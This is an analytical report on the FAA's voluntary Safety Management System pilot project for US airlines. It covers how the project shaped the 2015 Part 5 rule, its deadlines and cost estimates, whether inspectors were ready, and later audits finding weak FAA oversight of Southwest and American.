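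But some early joiners were slow too. Twenty-six airlines were in the project by November 2010, and only 19 were at level three or four in March 2014. Even if all 19 were early joiners, the other seven would still have been at level one or two after more than three years. Some of those seven may instead have merged with other airlines or left the project, as the number of US airlines fell from 90 to 83 between 2012 and 2014.

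Progress was also slow among companies that were not airlines. In March 2012, NetJets became the first fractional-ownership company to reach level three, according to AIN's *NetJets Kicks SMS Level Up a Notch* (2012). Flight Options, another fractional-ownership company, had been in the project since the proof of concept, so if it was still taking part, it had not reached that level in about five years. Metro Aviation, an air-ambulance company, was the first operator of any kind to reach level four, according to AIN's *Metro Aviation Achieves FAA's Fully-compliant SMS* (2022).

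The 58 airlines at the lower levels had probably made very different amounts of progress. An airline at the start of level one might have had little more than a promise from its chief executive and a half-finished gap analysis, while one near the end of level two had working processes for handling hazards that employees reported. GAO did not give separate figures for the two levels, so it is unclear how many of the 58 had moved beyond planning.

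Counting only level four as a success would be too harsh, since an airline learns a good deal from a gap analysis alone.

### Leaving, and the end of the pilot project

Airlines risked very little by stalling or leaving the pilot project. An airline that left broke no rule and did not endanger its certificate. It would lose the FAA's help and, once Congress had ordered a mandate, would have to do the work later anyway.

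The newsletter might have embarrassed a company that stayed at level one for years. But its list of participants was not very reliable. In March 2014 it listed 15 repair stations, though GAO's interviews suggested the true number was lower. If the FAA was equally relaxed about its list of airlines, some of the 77 may have been doing very little.

Four of the organisations GAO interviewed worried that taking part could expose a company to FAA action, because a hazard it recorded might also turn out to be a violation. The risk was smaller for airlines that reported promptly, since the FAA already waived fines for many violations that a company disclosed itself. Even so, a company that looked hard for problems could face a greater risk of FAA action than one that gave up.

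In August 2014 the FAA replaced the pilot project with the SMS Voluntary Program, which it based on Part 5, published five months later. Airlines from the pilot project could continue developing their systems with the same gap analysis tool. The August 2014 date comes from the FAA's January 2015 notice. A 2023 FAA notice in the Federal Register puts the change in 2018, but the earlier notice is more likely to be right because the FAA issued it within months of the change.

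For airlines, the new programme was voluntary for only a few months. Once Part 5 took effect, the FAA would treat an airline's failure to have an acceptable plan by March 9, 2016 like any other violation of aviation regulations. The programme continued for companies that were not required to have an SMS. According to the FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)*, it is open to flying schools, agricultural aircraft operators and helicopter companies that carry external loads, and the agency has since extended it to fractional-ownership operations.

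## Did the pilot make the 2015 rule workable for airlines?

The pilot probably made the rule workable for most airlines. In March 2014, a year before Part 5 took effect, 77 of the 83 airlines were already in the pilot project, and the project's guidance was close to the rule's final text. The project also gave the FAA sample plans and cost figures from real airlines. However, the FAA relied on the project's evidence most heavily to set the deadlines, and the evidence was weakest on that question. It is also hard to tell whether the volunteers went on to meet the mandate more cheaply than other airlines, or to fly more safely.

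### What airlines had to do by 2018

Part 5 took effect on March 9, 2015. Each airline had six months to submit an implementation plan, and the FAA had to approve the plan within twelve months, by March 9, 2016. The airline then needed a complete SMS, acceptable to the FAA, by March 9, 2018. (The rule first gave this date as January 8, 2018, but the FAA corrected it within days.)

In its January 2015 notice to staff, the FAA called the plan a roadmap that did not have to be complex. For each requirement in Part 5, the airline either cited a manual showing that it complied or explained what it would do, who would do it and by when. The FAA also warned its oversight offices about plans that left every component until the last month, because inspectors could not realistically evaluate a whole SMS at once.

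Companies that applied for a new certificate after March 9, 2015 had to show a complete SMS before the FAA would certify them, rather than getting three years to finish it.

### What the FAA took from the pilot project

The FAA based the final rule partly on lessons from its pilot projects, according to its *SMS for 121 Operators*. For example, the FAA reported in its 2010 proposal that not everyone in the pilot project understood that an SMS needs the direct, personal involvement of managers at every level. It therefore proposed that each airline define the safety responsibilities of everyone from line staff to the accountable executive, and Part 5 kept this requirement.

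The project also helped the FAA answer objections about small airlines. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy thought the rule would cost these airlines too much. It suggested limiting the rule to managing incidents, reporting them to the FAA and strategic decision-making. The FAA refused because this would have left out most of an SMS. Instead, it added a requirement that an SMS suit the airline's size, scope and complexity, and used the pilot participants to show how airlines of different sizes might organise one.

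The FAA surveyed the pilot project's participants about costs and used their answers to estimate that documentation materials would cost a small airline $24,000 over three years and a large one $337,500. In its 2010 proposal, the FAA expected an airline with a handful of aircraft to spend a total of about $253,500 a year for the first three years. By the 2015 final rule, that estimate had fallen to $164,500. The FAA also reversed its earlier conclusion that the rule would have a significant economic impact on small airlines, because the cost came to less than 2% of revenue at the 54 small airlines that reported their finances. The new estimates also drew on comments on the proposal, so the pilot project was only partly responsible for them.

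Part 5 lets airlines build on programmes they already have. This provision owes less to the pilot project, because the advisory committee had asked for it and many of the programmes were older than the project. The pilot did show that existing arrangements needed checking, as participants' gap analyses found incomplete or outdated documents and vague divisions of work between departments.

Reusing existing programmes would still take work. The FAA expected the 59 airlines with an ASAP to extend it to 67 more employee groups, nearly half of them flight attendants, at a combined cost of about $1.9 million a year. It assumed that the other 31 airlines would use the reporting tools in WBAT, its free software.

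### Was three years enough?

The FAA defended the three-year deadline with evidence from the pilot project. Twenty-four participating airlines had submitted implementation plans, and the typical plan had a full SMS in place within three years. No participant had said while drawing up its plan that it needed more time. The NTSB, Southwest and the unions representing pilots and flight attendants also found the deadline reasonable, but the Air Transport Association and the manufacturer Bombardier thought it was too short.

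But companies often underestimate how long their plans will take. Miami Air needed at least three years for the first two of the pilot project's four levels, and Republic took six years to get its SMS accepted. Neither airline faced a legal deadline when it started, so both may have moved more slowly than they could have. Still, the FAA would have had a stronger case if it had shown how long airlines actually took to finish.

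Part 5's three years included the time an airline spent writing its plan and waiting for approval. Bombardier, FedEx and an Alaskan safety group asked the FAA to leave that time out, but it did not. An airline whose plan was approved on the last possible day had only two years left, although it could start building its system before then. If the volunteers counted their three years from an approved plan, Part 5 gave airlines less time than the volunteers thought was needed.

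The FAA had to extrapolate to small airlines, because large and medium airlines made up much of the pilot project. It reasoned that if those airlines could build an SMS from the ground up in three years, small ones could build a simpler one in the same time. The FAA's own estimates fit this argument badly, because it expected planning and documenting an SMS to take 3,045 hours a year at a small airline and 2,732 at a medium one, possibly because larger airlines more often had quality systems to build on. For an airline with nine aeroplanes or fewer, 3,045 hours is about one and a half full-time jobs, and the FAA expected that the director of safety might be the only support staff.

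### Could the FAA approve ninety plans in a year?

The FAA's original proposal gave airlines six months to submit a plan for approval but set no deadline for the FAA to approve it. Several companies and trade groups wanted more time to write their plans, and some doubted that the agency could handle about 90 at once. FedEx suggested giving the FAA three months to approve each plan. The FAA kept the six-month deadline for airlines and gave itself until the end of the first year to approve the plans.

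The FAA based that timetable on the one-year average from the pilot project, which came from a study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. But the average covered only 17 plans, all that the FAA had validated by January 2012. Elsewhere in the rule, the FAA wrote that all participants had developed a plan and had it validated. The figure of 17 is more believable because it is specific and dated, and many airlines had joined too recently to have finished.

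The average covers only the airlines that had finished, and those still working may have been slower. Twenty-six airlines were in the project by November 2010. Fourteen months later, 17 plans had been validated, so at least nine of those airlines still had no validated plan, unless some had merged or left the project. The average for all participants was therefore probably longer than a year.

The volunteers may also have been better prepared than other airlines. Membership in the project was not very selective, since it included 72 of about 90 airlines, but finishing a plan was much more so. Most small airlines had not begun implementing anything by mid-2012. The 17 airlines used to calculate the average were probably better organised or better staffed than most.

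The FAA's workload was another problem. The agency had validated 17 plans in more than four years. Under Part 5, it could receive about 90 on the last day for submission and have six months to decide on them all. Only 24 airlines had submitted plans earlier, so the FAA may have been able to handle more, but nobody had tested the process at anything like the required volume.

The timetable was still more realistic in 2015 than these figures suggest, largely because the rule came late. The FAA's data dated from January 2012, and airlines had since had three more years to work. By March 2014, 19 airlines had reached the upper two levels of the pilot project and were well past planning, and an unknown number at level two had also finished their plans. Many airlines would therefore only need to revise a plan in 2015, and a legal deadline would push the rest to move faster than volunteers. Although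 the average was weak evidence, the FAA was probably right that most airlines could meet the timetable.

### What changed after the proposal

The FAA made two notable changes to the content of the rule, and public comments seem to have driven both.

The proposed rule defined a hazard as any condition that could lead to injury, illness, death, or damage to property or the environment, which could have included a baggage handler's sore back. Of the thirteen commenters on the definition, only the University of Southern California wanted it to cover areas such as finance and human resources. The FAA narrowed the definition to aircraft accidents because a wider one would not have matched its legal authority. It did not cite experience from the pilot project.

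The second change let airlines have more than one manager run the SMS from day to day. The proposal required the accountable executive to appoint a single management representative, and the pilot project's guidance had also called for one member of management. Commenters asked why an airline could not use a team. The FAA agreed and required "sufficient management personnel" instead.

The FAA changed the requirement because commenters had objected to it, but the pilot project may have helped indirectly by showing that a team could work. Large participants already ran their systems through committees in each division, and the FAA used those committees as an example of a structure that would satisfy the new wording.

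The FAA also dropped the words "continuous" and "periodic" from its monitoring requirements. One commenter had worried that continuous monitoring might mean watching a system 24 hours a day.

### Why participants got no automatic credit

The FAA had said in its 2010 proposal that pilot participants would follow the same process as everyone else, and it kept to this even though airlines asked for credit. Participants had built their systems to the FAA's 2010 circular, which differed from Part 5 in places. The FAA also refused credit for systems built to other organisations' standards, such as the airline industry's international safety audit, because it had never reviewed them.

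Participants instead had to compare their systems with Part 5. In its January 2015 notice, the FAA supplied a table of the differences it had found. The main ones were:

| Subject | Pilot project guidance | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | "Top management" | A single accountable executive who controls the money and staff |
| Who runs the SMS | One member of management | As many managers as the airline needs |
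| Employee reports | The airline encourages employees to report hazards | The airline defines the requirements for reporting |
| Review of the safety policy | The organisation reviews it | The accountable executive reviews it |
| Identifying hazards and analysing, assessing and controlling risk | Already required | No change noted |

Most of the differences concerned responsibilities, policy and records. The FAA noted no change to the main steps of safety risk management, except for more detail on how airlines should describe a system before looking for hazards in it. This is some of the best evidence that the pilot prepared airlines for the rule, because risk management was the component they had found least familiar.

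An airline that found gaps amended its old plan to close them and sent the amended plan to its oversight office. Airlines that found no gaps still had to submit a plan. An airline that had completed level three could instead write a new, abridged plan covering only the differences in the FAA's table. Nine airlines had completed level three by March 2014, and more may have done so before the September 2015 deadline.

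FAA inspectors had to judge each system against Part 5 itself. The FAA told them that they did not have to accept or reject anything on the basis of its table. A participant could therefore satisfy the pilot project and still fail to comply with the rule.

The FAA was reasonable to refuse automatic credit. It had validated many participants' plans without seeing a finished system, so an exemption would have covered work that some airlines had barely begun. Participants also lost little by having to make the comparison, since the differences were modest.

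### Costs and benefits

The FAA's estimates for the proposal and the final rule cover different periods, so their totals are not directly comparable. All amounts are in 2010 dollars. The present values discount future amounts by 7% a year, which gives less weight to later benefits.

| | 2010 proposal, over 20 years | 2015 rule, over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | $710.8 million | $224.3 million |
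| Benefits | $1,143.1 million | $205.0 million to $472.3 million |
| Present value of costs | $375.5 million | $135.1 million |
| Present value of benefits | $500.8 million | $104.9 million to $241.9 million |

For the final rule, the FAA counted 123 accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010, but it did not claim that an SMS would have prevented all of them. The benefits depended on airlines finding and addressing hazards like those behind the accidents, so the FAA gave a range of benefits based on examples of what airlines might do.

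The low estimate of benefits is $19.3 million below the costs, partly because the FAA chose a ten-year period that began in 2014 and included only seven years of benefits. It counted costs from the start but benefits only from 2017, when airlines would have systems in use. Discounting also reduces the benefits by a larger share than the costs, because the spending comes first.

The rule's benefits would have compared better with its costs over a longer period. In a separate estimate of the paperwork burden, the FAA put start-up costs for the first three years at about $59.5 million. If these are part of the $224.3 million, at most $165 million is left for the other seven years, or about $24 million a year. The low estimate of benefits averages about $29 million a year over the same seven years. On these rough figures, even the low estimate of benefits exceeds the running costs once the systems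 are in place, and total benefits would catch up with total costs a few years after 2023, before discounting.

These figures still exclude the cost of fixing hazards, which could vary greatly. The extra runway check that might have prevented the Comair crash would cost very little. The FAA's other example was Air Midwest Flight 5481, which crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003, killing 21 people. A contractor's mechanics had incorrectly adjusted the controls for the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. The FAA suggested that an airline might prevent such an accident by moving the work to a certified repair station or posting more of its own experienced staff at the contractor. Either would probably add costs every year.

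The benefits also depend heavily on single accidents. The FAA valued each life saved at $8.9 million, so preventing one crash as deadly as Comair's, which killed 49 people, would be worth about $436 million, close to the high estimate of benefits for the whole decade. Preventing one such crash would easily pay for the rule, not counting the cost of fixing hazards, but preventing only minor accidents might not. The FAA could learn a good deal about costs from the pilot project, but the project was too small and too short to show how often an SMS would prevent a major crash.

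Congress had already ordered a mandate, so none of this could have decided whether airlines would face one. The estimates mattered more for how the FAA designed the rule. For example, the agency considered giving airlines longer to comply, but concluded that the small savings would not make up for the delay in safety benefits.

### Were airlines ready by March 2018?

Officials were confident when they announced the rule. FAA head Michael Huerta told reporters that more than 90% of US airlines already shared some data with the agency or took part in a voluntary SMS programme, according to AIN's *FAA Releases Final Rule Requiring Airline Safety Systems* (2015). The FAA wrote in its *Safety Management System Rule* that its safety data covered about 96% of US airlines' commercial operations. Neither figure shows how many airlines had a working SMS. An airline could count towards the first by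 sharing a little data, and the data behind the second included employee reports, which an airline can collect without managing risk well.

Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, said in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015) that its members had adopted SMS long before it became a rule. Some had, but in March 2014 most airlines in the pilot project were still at the project's first two levels.

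MARPA's *Air Carrier SMS Deadline Looms* (2017) reported that six months before the deadline, most major airlines had an SMS but some smaller ones might not. MARPA represents companies that make replacement aircraft parts, so its members dealt with airlines regularly. The article gave no figures and came out before the deadline, so it cannot show how many airlines were late or whether any missed it. Its account fits the earlier pattern, in which small airlines joined the pilot project but were slow to start building their systems.

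A later FAA paperwork statement is weak evidence that existing airlines had mostly finished the transition. The agency revised its analysis to reflect SMS implementation and made a new projection of how many applicants for a first certificate would have to submit a plan. These changes would make sense if existing airlines had mostly finished, but the statement does not give the number that complied.

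The nine airlines at level four in March 2014 had a head start. They already had what the FAA considered a fully functional SMS four years before the deadline, so they had to adjust it to Part 5 rather than build one.

It is much harder to say whether participants spent less overall. They had free advice and could spread the work over more years, but they also paid for an SMS earlier and then had to revise it. An airline that waited could build its SMS once, to the final rule, and learn from others' mistakes. Only six of the 83 airlines were outside the project in March 2014, which is too few for a reliable comparison, and airlines that held out that long probably differed from the rest in other ways.

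### Did flying become safer?

US airlines were already becoming much safer before most of them had an SMS. In its 2015 announcement, the U.S. Department of Transportation credited industry and government with cutting the risk of death in commercial air travel by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The pilot project began only in 2007, so it can explain at most a small part of that improvement. Any later fall in accidents could have continued the same trend, due to causes such as better equipment, better training or the older reporting programmes.

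Comparing participants with non-participants would not help much either. The FAA's 123 accidents average about 12 a year across some 90 airlines. At that rate, six average airlines would together have less than one such accident a year, and six small ones would probably have fewer still. A few years without one among the non-participants would therefore be almost no evidence of whether they managed risk worse than the participants.

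What airlines did with their systems, such as how soon they noticed a hazard and whether their fix worked, would be more informative than their own assessments or the FAA's acceptance of an SMS. Six airlines reported good results to the FAA in 2009, but they were assessing themselves. The FAA's acceptance isn't enough either, because auditors later found weaknesses in how Southwest and American managed risk under the mandate.

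## Were FAA inspectors ready when the rule arrived?

FAA inspectors were probably ready to review airlines' implementation plans when Part 5 took effect in March 2015. There is much less evidence that they could judge whether an airline's risk assessments were sound. Most had taken an introductory SMS course, and many had seen plans during the pilot project, but the FAA was still designing training on how to assess a finished system.

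### The case that the pilot project helped

The FAA expected no long delays in approving plans under Part 5, because many oversight offices had already seen such plans in the pilot project. Almost every airline had joined the project by March 2014, so the FAA inspectors assigned to those airlines had, at least in theory, an SMS to observe.

Inspectors at nine airlines, including some of the largest, had the best chance to learn because they could watch a complete, level-four SMS in use a year before the rule took effect. According to GAO, the airlines at level four in March 2014 were American, American Eagle, Compass, Delta, Hawaiian, Miami Air, PSA, United and US Airways.

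By November 2013, the FAA had also given initial SMS training to more than 2,700 of its about 3,900 Flight Standards inspectors, or roughly 69%. Some of the other 1,200 did not need it because their jobs did not involve airlines, so the share among airline inspectors may have been higher, but GAO gave no separate figure for them.

Some inspectors had useful practice from outside the pilot project, through ASAP, the employee-reporting programme described earlier, which many airlines had. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2010), each employee group's programme typically had an event review committee of airline managers, FAA oversight staff and the group's representative, if it had one. The committee decided whether to accept each report and what the airline should do about it. In the earlier example of the confusing procedure for loading the flight management computer,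 the committee's FAA member would have read the crews' reports and helped choose a fix.

That probably gave inspectors better practice at judging hazards than reading an implementation plan did. But the committee dealt with problems that employees had already noticed, and its FAA member shared in the decision. Under Part 5, an inspector also has to judge assessments that the airline made alone, often of changes that have not yet caused any trouble.

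### Skills the FAA had not measured

In September 2012, GAO reported that the FAA did not know whether its workforce had the skills that SMS required. FAA officials acknowledged that employees lacked some of those skills and that training existing staff would not always be enough. The agency's implementation plan recommended that each branch analyse its staffing needs, but none had done so. Experts told GAO that the FAA might not have the inspectors to oversee SMS at individual airlines and airports.

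The skills officials described as missing were mostly those of specialists, such as engineers who could build complex models from safety data. Inspectors need to question an airline's analysis more than do their own, so the report is weaker evidence about inspectors than it first appears. It does show that the FAA had not checked whether inspectors had the skills they needed. The agency also did not require employees' performance plans to include SMS tasks, so an inspector's annual review might not have mentioned them.

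GAO recommended that the FAA analyse its workforce. In 2016, the year after Part 5 took effect, GAO confirmed that the FAA had surveyed the skills of staff who analyse safety risks and data, and had found gaps. The survey seems to have covered these analysts rather than inspectors in general. The Flight Safety Foundation's *GAO: FAA Needs Recurrent Assessments of Safety Workforce 'Competency Gaps'* reported that in 2020 local managers were still deciding for themselves whether their inspectors had the right skills.

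### What companies and airports told GAO

For its 2014 report, GAO interviewed 20 organisations that the FAA had included in its pilots: five airlines, five airports, five repair stations and five manufacturers. It chose them to vary in characteristics such as size, type of business and progress with SMS. They were not a statistical sample, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole industry or any part of it. GAO asked each organisation to rate five possible challenges, including FAA oversight, on a scale from "not a challenge" to "a very great challenge".

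| View | Organisations, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about FAA oversight was a challenge | 17 |
| It was a great or very great challenge (included in the 17) | 12 |
| FAA inspectors might not have enough training to oversee SMS | 9 |
| Inspectors might interpret the requirements inconsistently | 6 |
| Pleased with the FAA's collaboration and communication in the pilots | 14 |

At least 11 organisations must have been both pleased with the FAA and uncertain about its oversight. They had enjoyed working with the agency on a voluntary project, but it had not told them what inspectors would look for once an SMS was compulsory.

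The figures are harder to apply to airline inspectors. Flight Standards oversees airlines and repair stations, while other FAA branches oversee airports and manufacturers. At least seven of the 17 organisations that were uncertain must therefore have dealt with Flight Standards, but all nine that doubted inspectors' training could have been airports and manufacturers. Three trade groups shared these doubts. In comments on the proposed rule, which came more directly from airlines, JetBlue, Omni Air and the Regional Airline Association all told the FAA that training and guidance for inspectors were essential, a milder claim than saying that inspectors lacked training.

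Some of the six organisations that feared inconsistency were smaller, and some held several certificates. One company with facilities in several FAA districts expected inspectors in each to interpret the rules differently. Airlines and airports had similarly worried in 2012 that the FAA might hold two organisations of the same size to different standards. FAA officials agreed that inconsistency was a challenge and said they planned more inspector training.

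The FAA already had a long-standing problem interpreting its ordinary rules consistently. A committee it set up in 2012 to address the problem made six recommendations. The FAA responded with a preliminary plan in July 2013 but gave no date for a detailed one. An SMS leaves more room for disagreement than most rules do, because each airline chooses its own scales for severity and likelihood. The six organisations therefore had good reason to worry.

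### The rule first, the guidance later

The most serious finding in the 2014 report did not depend on the 20 interviews. FAA officials told GAO that they would finalise the SMS rules before dealing with oversight. In June 2014, about three months before the FAA expected to publish the airline rule, Flight Standards had not established guidance for inspectors on overseeing airlines' SMS implementation or added the subject to its training. The FAA also had no complete plan for using the data these systems would produce, or for finding staff to analyse them, although GAO had asked for a data plan in 2010.

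In its March 2010 report, the FAA's advisory committee had asked for a different sequence, with the agency's planning, guidance and workforce training in place before companies implemented SMS. It also suggested phasing in the requirements, partly according to the FAA's ability to oversee them.

In 2014 the FAA could still meet the committee's condition, read literally, because no airline had to do anything until the rule took effect. But most airlines were already building their systems. GAO warned that they might need help as soon as the rule came out, because each would have to check its existing work against the final text and might ask its FAA inspectors what to change.

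GAO did not record why officials chose to wait, but one likely reason is that the rule could still change. Inspectors have to judge an airline against the final text, and guidance written for a draft could include requirements that were later dropped. Six commenters on the 2010 proposal, including Boeing and GE, had already asked the FAA to withdraw a draft order for inspectors and issue something simpler. They thought the draft was too prescriptive and worried that it went well beyond the proposed rule. The FAA revised the draft instead of withdrawing it.

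The draft order shows that the FAA had begun some of its work on oversight. It also makes the delay harder to justify, because the agency had a draft to work from more than three years before the final rule came out, and the rule changed little in that time. The FAA itself described the changes between the proposal and the final rule as "not significant".

Waiting for the rule made more sense for written guidance than for training, because a handbook has to cite the right paragraph of the rule. If an inspector had learned in 2013 how to question an airline's estimate that a tail scrape would happen once in several decades, they would not have had to relearn anything when the FAA narrowed its definition of a hazard. The FAA could have taught this kind of judgement during the years it waited for the rule, using real assessments from airlines in the pilot project that agreed to share them.

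### What inspectors had by March 2015

Companies and trade groups had asked about inspectors, and the FAA replied in the 2015 rule that it had written clear guidance and would provide it before the rule took effect. It added that specialists in its SMS Program Office could help field inspectors. Airline inspectors were already receiving training in the principles of SMS, and the FAA was designing more training to make them better at assessing whether an airline's SMS complied with Part 5.

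Two months before the rule took effect, the FAA had a course on what an SMS is but was still designing the course on how to assess one.

The FAA issued guidance on time. On January 8, 2015, the day it published Part 5, it sent Flight Standards staff Notice N 8900.281, on approving implementation plans. Under the notice, an oversight office was supposed to look at an airline's plan periodically while the airline was writing it and give informal feedback. Once the plan was submitted, the office checked that it was on time and complete, then decided whether the airline could realistically comply by March 2018.

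The Program Office then checked whether the airline had named a suitable accountable executive, covered every process that Part 5 required and assigned enough people to the work. It also checked whether the airline and its inspectors had planned enough activity to confirm compliance on time. This central review probably made decisions on plans more consistent, and consistency was one of the industry's main concerns.

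An inspector could answer most of these questions without judging any risk assessments. For example, an airline's plan might make the director of safety responsible for publishing a risk-rating procedure by June 2016. The inspector could check whether the entry has a named person and a realistic date. The airline might not have rated any risks under the new procedure yet, so there might be no assessments to judge.

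The notice gave less guidance on finished systems. It said oversight offices would later have to compare each part of the operation, such as maintenance or cabin services, with Part 5. It also listed optional inspection questionnaires for the four SMS components. The questionnaires belonged to an oversight system that the FAA was replacing, so inspectors would soon have to switch to new versions. Inspectors also had to continue all their normal oversight while reviewing the plans.

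An airline that disagreed with its inspectors could appeal through an existing FAA process, the Consistency and Standardization Initiative. This gave airlines some protection from inspectors who were too strict, but it was less useful for correcting lenient ones, because an airline has little reason to appeal when an inspector accepts a weak risk assessment.

FAA inspectors did not need every skill on the first day, because airlines had six months to submit their plans and three years to finish their systems. But inspectors at the 19 airlines in the upper two levels of the pilot project already had working systems to look at.

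### How GAO closed its recommendation

In 2014, GAO recommended that the FAA develop a plan for overseeing SMS, including guidance and training for inspectors, by the time it published the final rules. GAO later marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented".

GAO gave two main reasons. First, the FAA had trained inspectors as part of the voluntary programme, and had given staff who oversaw the largest airlines both theoretical and practical instruction. Second, it had issued more guidance shortly after publishing the rule.

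In its explanation, GAO mentions neither a separate oversight plan nor any test of what inspectors had learned. It predicts that the training and guidance will strengthen oversight. The closure is therefore good evidence that the FAA delivered courses and documents, but weak evidence that inspectors could use them well.

It also gives little information about small airlines, which had been slower to start building their systems. Their inspectors therefore probably had less experience with SMS than inspectors at large airlines. If the practical training went mainly to staff at the largest airlines, the inspectors with the least experience may also have had the least instruction.

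### Terms, plans and judgement

"Ready" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for each is different.

| What an inspector might have gained | Main sources before March 2015 | Evidence that inspectors had it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with SMS terms | Initial training and the pilot project | Good: more than 2,700 had completed the training by November 2013 |
| Practice in reviewing plans | The pilot project | Fair: many offices had seen plans, but the FAA had validated only 17 by January 2012, and headquarters did some of the work |
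| Skill in judging whether a risk assessment is sound | Airlines with working systems, and ASAP review committees | Weak: few airlines had finished systems, and neither GAO nor the FAA reported any test of this skill |

Knowing the terms is useful because an inspector and an airline that use "hazard" or "risk" differently can waste a lot of time before they reach any real disagreement. GAO's 2012 report described an airport and the FAA's own air traffic branch that could not agree on how to run part of a safety risk management panel, because each had its own definitions and procedures. The FAA issued a common policy that April.

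Inspectors in the pilot project practised reviewing plans more directly than any other task, and it was also the first task Part 5 required of them. The FAA's confidence about this stage was reasonable, at least for offices that had taken a plan all the way through validation.

Judging a risk assessment takes a different kind of practice. In the read-back example, an inspector has to ask whether crews will do the read-back on a busy morning and whether other airlines have tried it. To improve, the inspector needs to make many such judgements and later learn which were wrong.

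The pilot project offered some chances to do this, because airlines at level two were already assessing real risks. But most airlines were still at level one or two in March 2014, and some of those may still have been planning.

Inspectors in the pilot project also had little practice making negative findings that airlines had to act on, since an airline could ignore their criticism or leave the project. Under Part 5, an inspector who found an SMS unacceptable would be telling the airline that it was violating federal regulations.

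## What did auditors find once the systems were mandatory?

After the March 2018 deadline, auditors found that FAA inspectors often did not check whether airlines' risk assessments were sound. At Southwest, the FAA accepted the airline's own "low risk" ratings as justification for continued violations of safety rules. At American, which had reached the top level of the pilot project, inspectors accepted weak explanations for maintenance errors and did not routinely check how the airline had rated the risks.

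The auditors worked for the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), which reviews the department's agencies independently of their managers. They reported on the FAA's oversight of Allegiant in December 2019, Southwest in February 2020 and American in October 2021. Their reports are therefore better evidence about the FAA's inspectors than about how well the airlines managed risk.

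### How far each airline had got in the pilot project

American had gone furthest. US Airways, which merged with American in December 2013, committed to the project in 2008 and had every operating department at level four by February 2011, according to a company press release (AviationPros, *FAA Validates US Airways' Safety Management System*, 2011). The FAA validated American's own system in 2012, according to the airline's slides (American Airlines, *The Future Through History*, 2016). GAO listed both airlines at level four in March 2014.

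FAA inspectors therefore had at least seven years to watch a finished SMS at American before the inspections described below. They also had some direct practice, since American's 2013 slides list staff from the FAA office overseeing the airline among the people who had analysed how stress and fatigue might affect safety during its reorganisation.

Neither Southwest nor Allegiant was at level four, the top level, in March 2014. Both were probably in the project, since only six of the 83 airlines were outside it. GAO named only the airlines at level four, so either could have been at any of the three lower levels.

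This makes American the fairest test of whether the pilot project prepared inspectors. If inspectors struggled there, years of access to a working SMS had not been enough, whereas any who struggled at Southwest or Allegiant may have had less to learn from. The test is imperfect because inspectors change jobs, and some of those at American in 2020 may have arrived long after the pilot project ended.

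### "Low risk" as a reason to keep flying

The inspector general began the Southwest audit after a hotline complaint in early 2018 and an engine failure on Southwest Flight 1380 that April. Debris from the engine broke into the cabin, and one passenger died. *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020) describes two violations that the FAA allowed to continue for a long time.

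One problem resembled the earlier example of crews typing the wrong weight into a flight computer. Southwest's ground workers counted bags by hand and recorded where they had loaded them. A gate agent then typed the information into a computer that sent it to the pilots. They made mistakes in counting, loading and typing, so some pilots received the wrong weight and balance figures. The FAA learned of the problem in January 2018 and opened an investigation because more pilots were filing safety reports.

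Southwest agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights, investigate any weight error above 300 pounds, and report errors above 1,500 pounds through the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme (VDRP). Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest had more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds. Between 7 and 24 errors a month exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

The 1,500-pound threshold came from Southwest. FAA regulations require accurate figures but do not define "accurate", and the airline submitted an analysis concluding that smaller errors did not harm safety. The FAA did not accept the threshold as a definition, but used it to decide which errors Southwest had to report.

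The VDRP also requires an airline to stop a violation immediately, but Southwest kept disclosing new cases and the FAA kept accepting them. The principal inspector, who led this part of the FAA's oversight, defended accepting them because the airline had rated the errors as low risk. He added that doing so saved his office administrative work. The FAA repeatedly gave Southwest more time to find the root cause, although the principal inspector doubted that the airline had found it. The agency then closed its investigation without a penalty.

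The other violation involved 88 used aircraft that Southwest bought between 2014 and 2018, mostly from foreign airlines. Before such an aircraft can carry passengers, the FAA must confirm that it meets US standards. This work normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft, and the agency leaves most of it to outside representatives called designees. Designees approved 71 of the 88 on the same day that a repair station inspected them. They relied on Southwest's summaries and did not review the full records.

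FAA inspectors began finding undocumented major repairs on Southwest aircraft in 2017. They agreed to a two-year plan that let Southwest keep flying the aircraft while it inspected them. By October 2019 the airline had inspected 39, and 24 of those had repairs that were undocumented, unverifiable or below standard. Southwest had flown those 24 aircraft more than 150,000 times, carrying up to 17.2 million passengers. These figures don't measure how likely an accident was.

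The auditors briefed the FAA that month. The head of the FAA's internal audit office then urged the administrator to act immediately and consider suspending the aircraft's certificates. Instead, FAA officials asked Southwest for more risk assessments.

Part 5 doesn't let an airline use its SMS in this way. The FAA can exempt an airline from a rule only if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety. The auditors told the FAA to either make Southwest comply with the weight rules or justify an exemption.

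Southwest may have been right that small weight errors were harmless. In its reply to the audit, the FAA wrote that the errors rarely had a significant effect on how an aircraft was loaded, and that inspectors from the office that oversees Alaska Airlines had reviewed the matter in July 2018 and found the approach appropriate. But the FAA could have tested the airline's analysis and, if it was sound, openly granted an exemption. Instead, it tolerated the errors informally and let the analysis substitute for a regulatory decision.

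### Risk assessments that inspectors did not review

Inspectors at Southwest did not consistently evaluate the airline's risk assessments, and the FAA had given them no guidance on how to do it.

For example, inspectors approved major changes to Southwest's pilot training, including how pilots should recover from stalls and bounced landings. An FAA manager called them the biggest change to pilot training in decades. Southwest had not done the risk assessment, and no inspector asked for it. An inspector could have caught this by asking for the document, without any special skill in judging risk.

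A second case did call for judgement. In February 2019, a Southwest plane carrying 146 passengers struck the runway with both wings while trying to land in gusty winds at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut. After investigating, the FAA cited the gusts, among other factors, and recommended that Southwest consider including gusts in all its wind limits. Southwest had concluded in its own risk assessment that these factors were not hazards. The FAA did not know this, so it never asked the airline to defend its conclusion.

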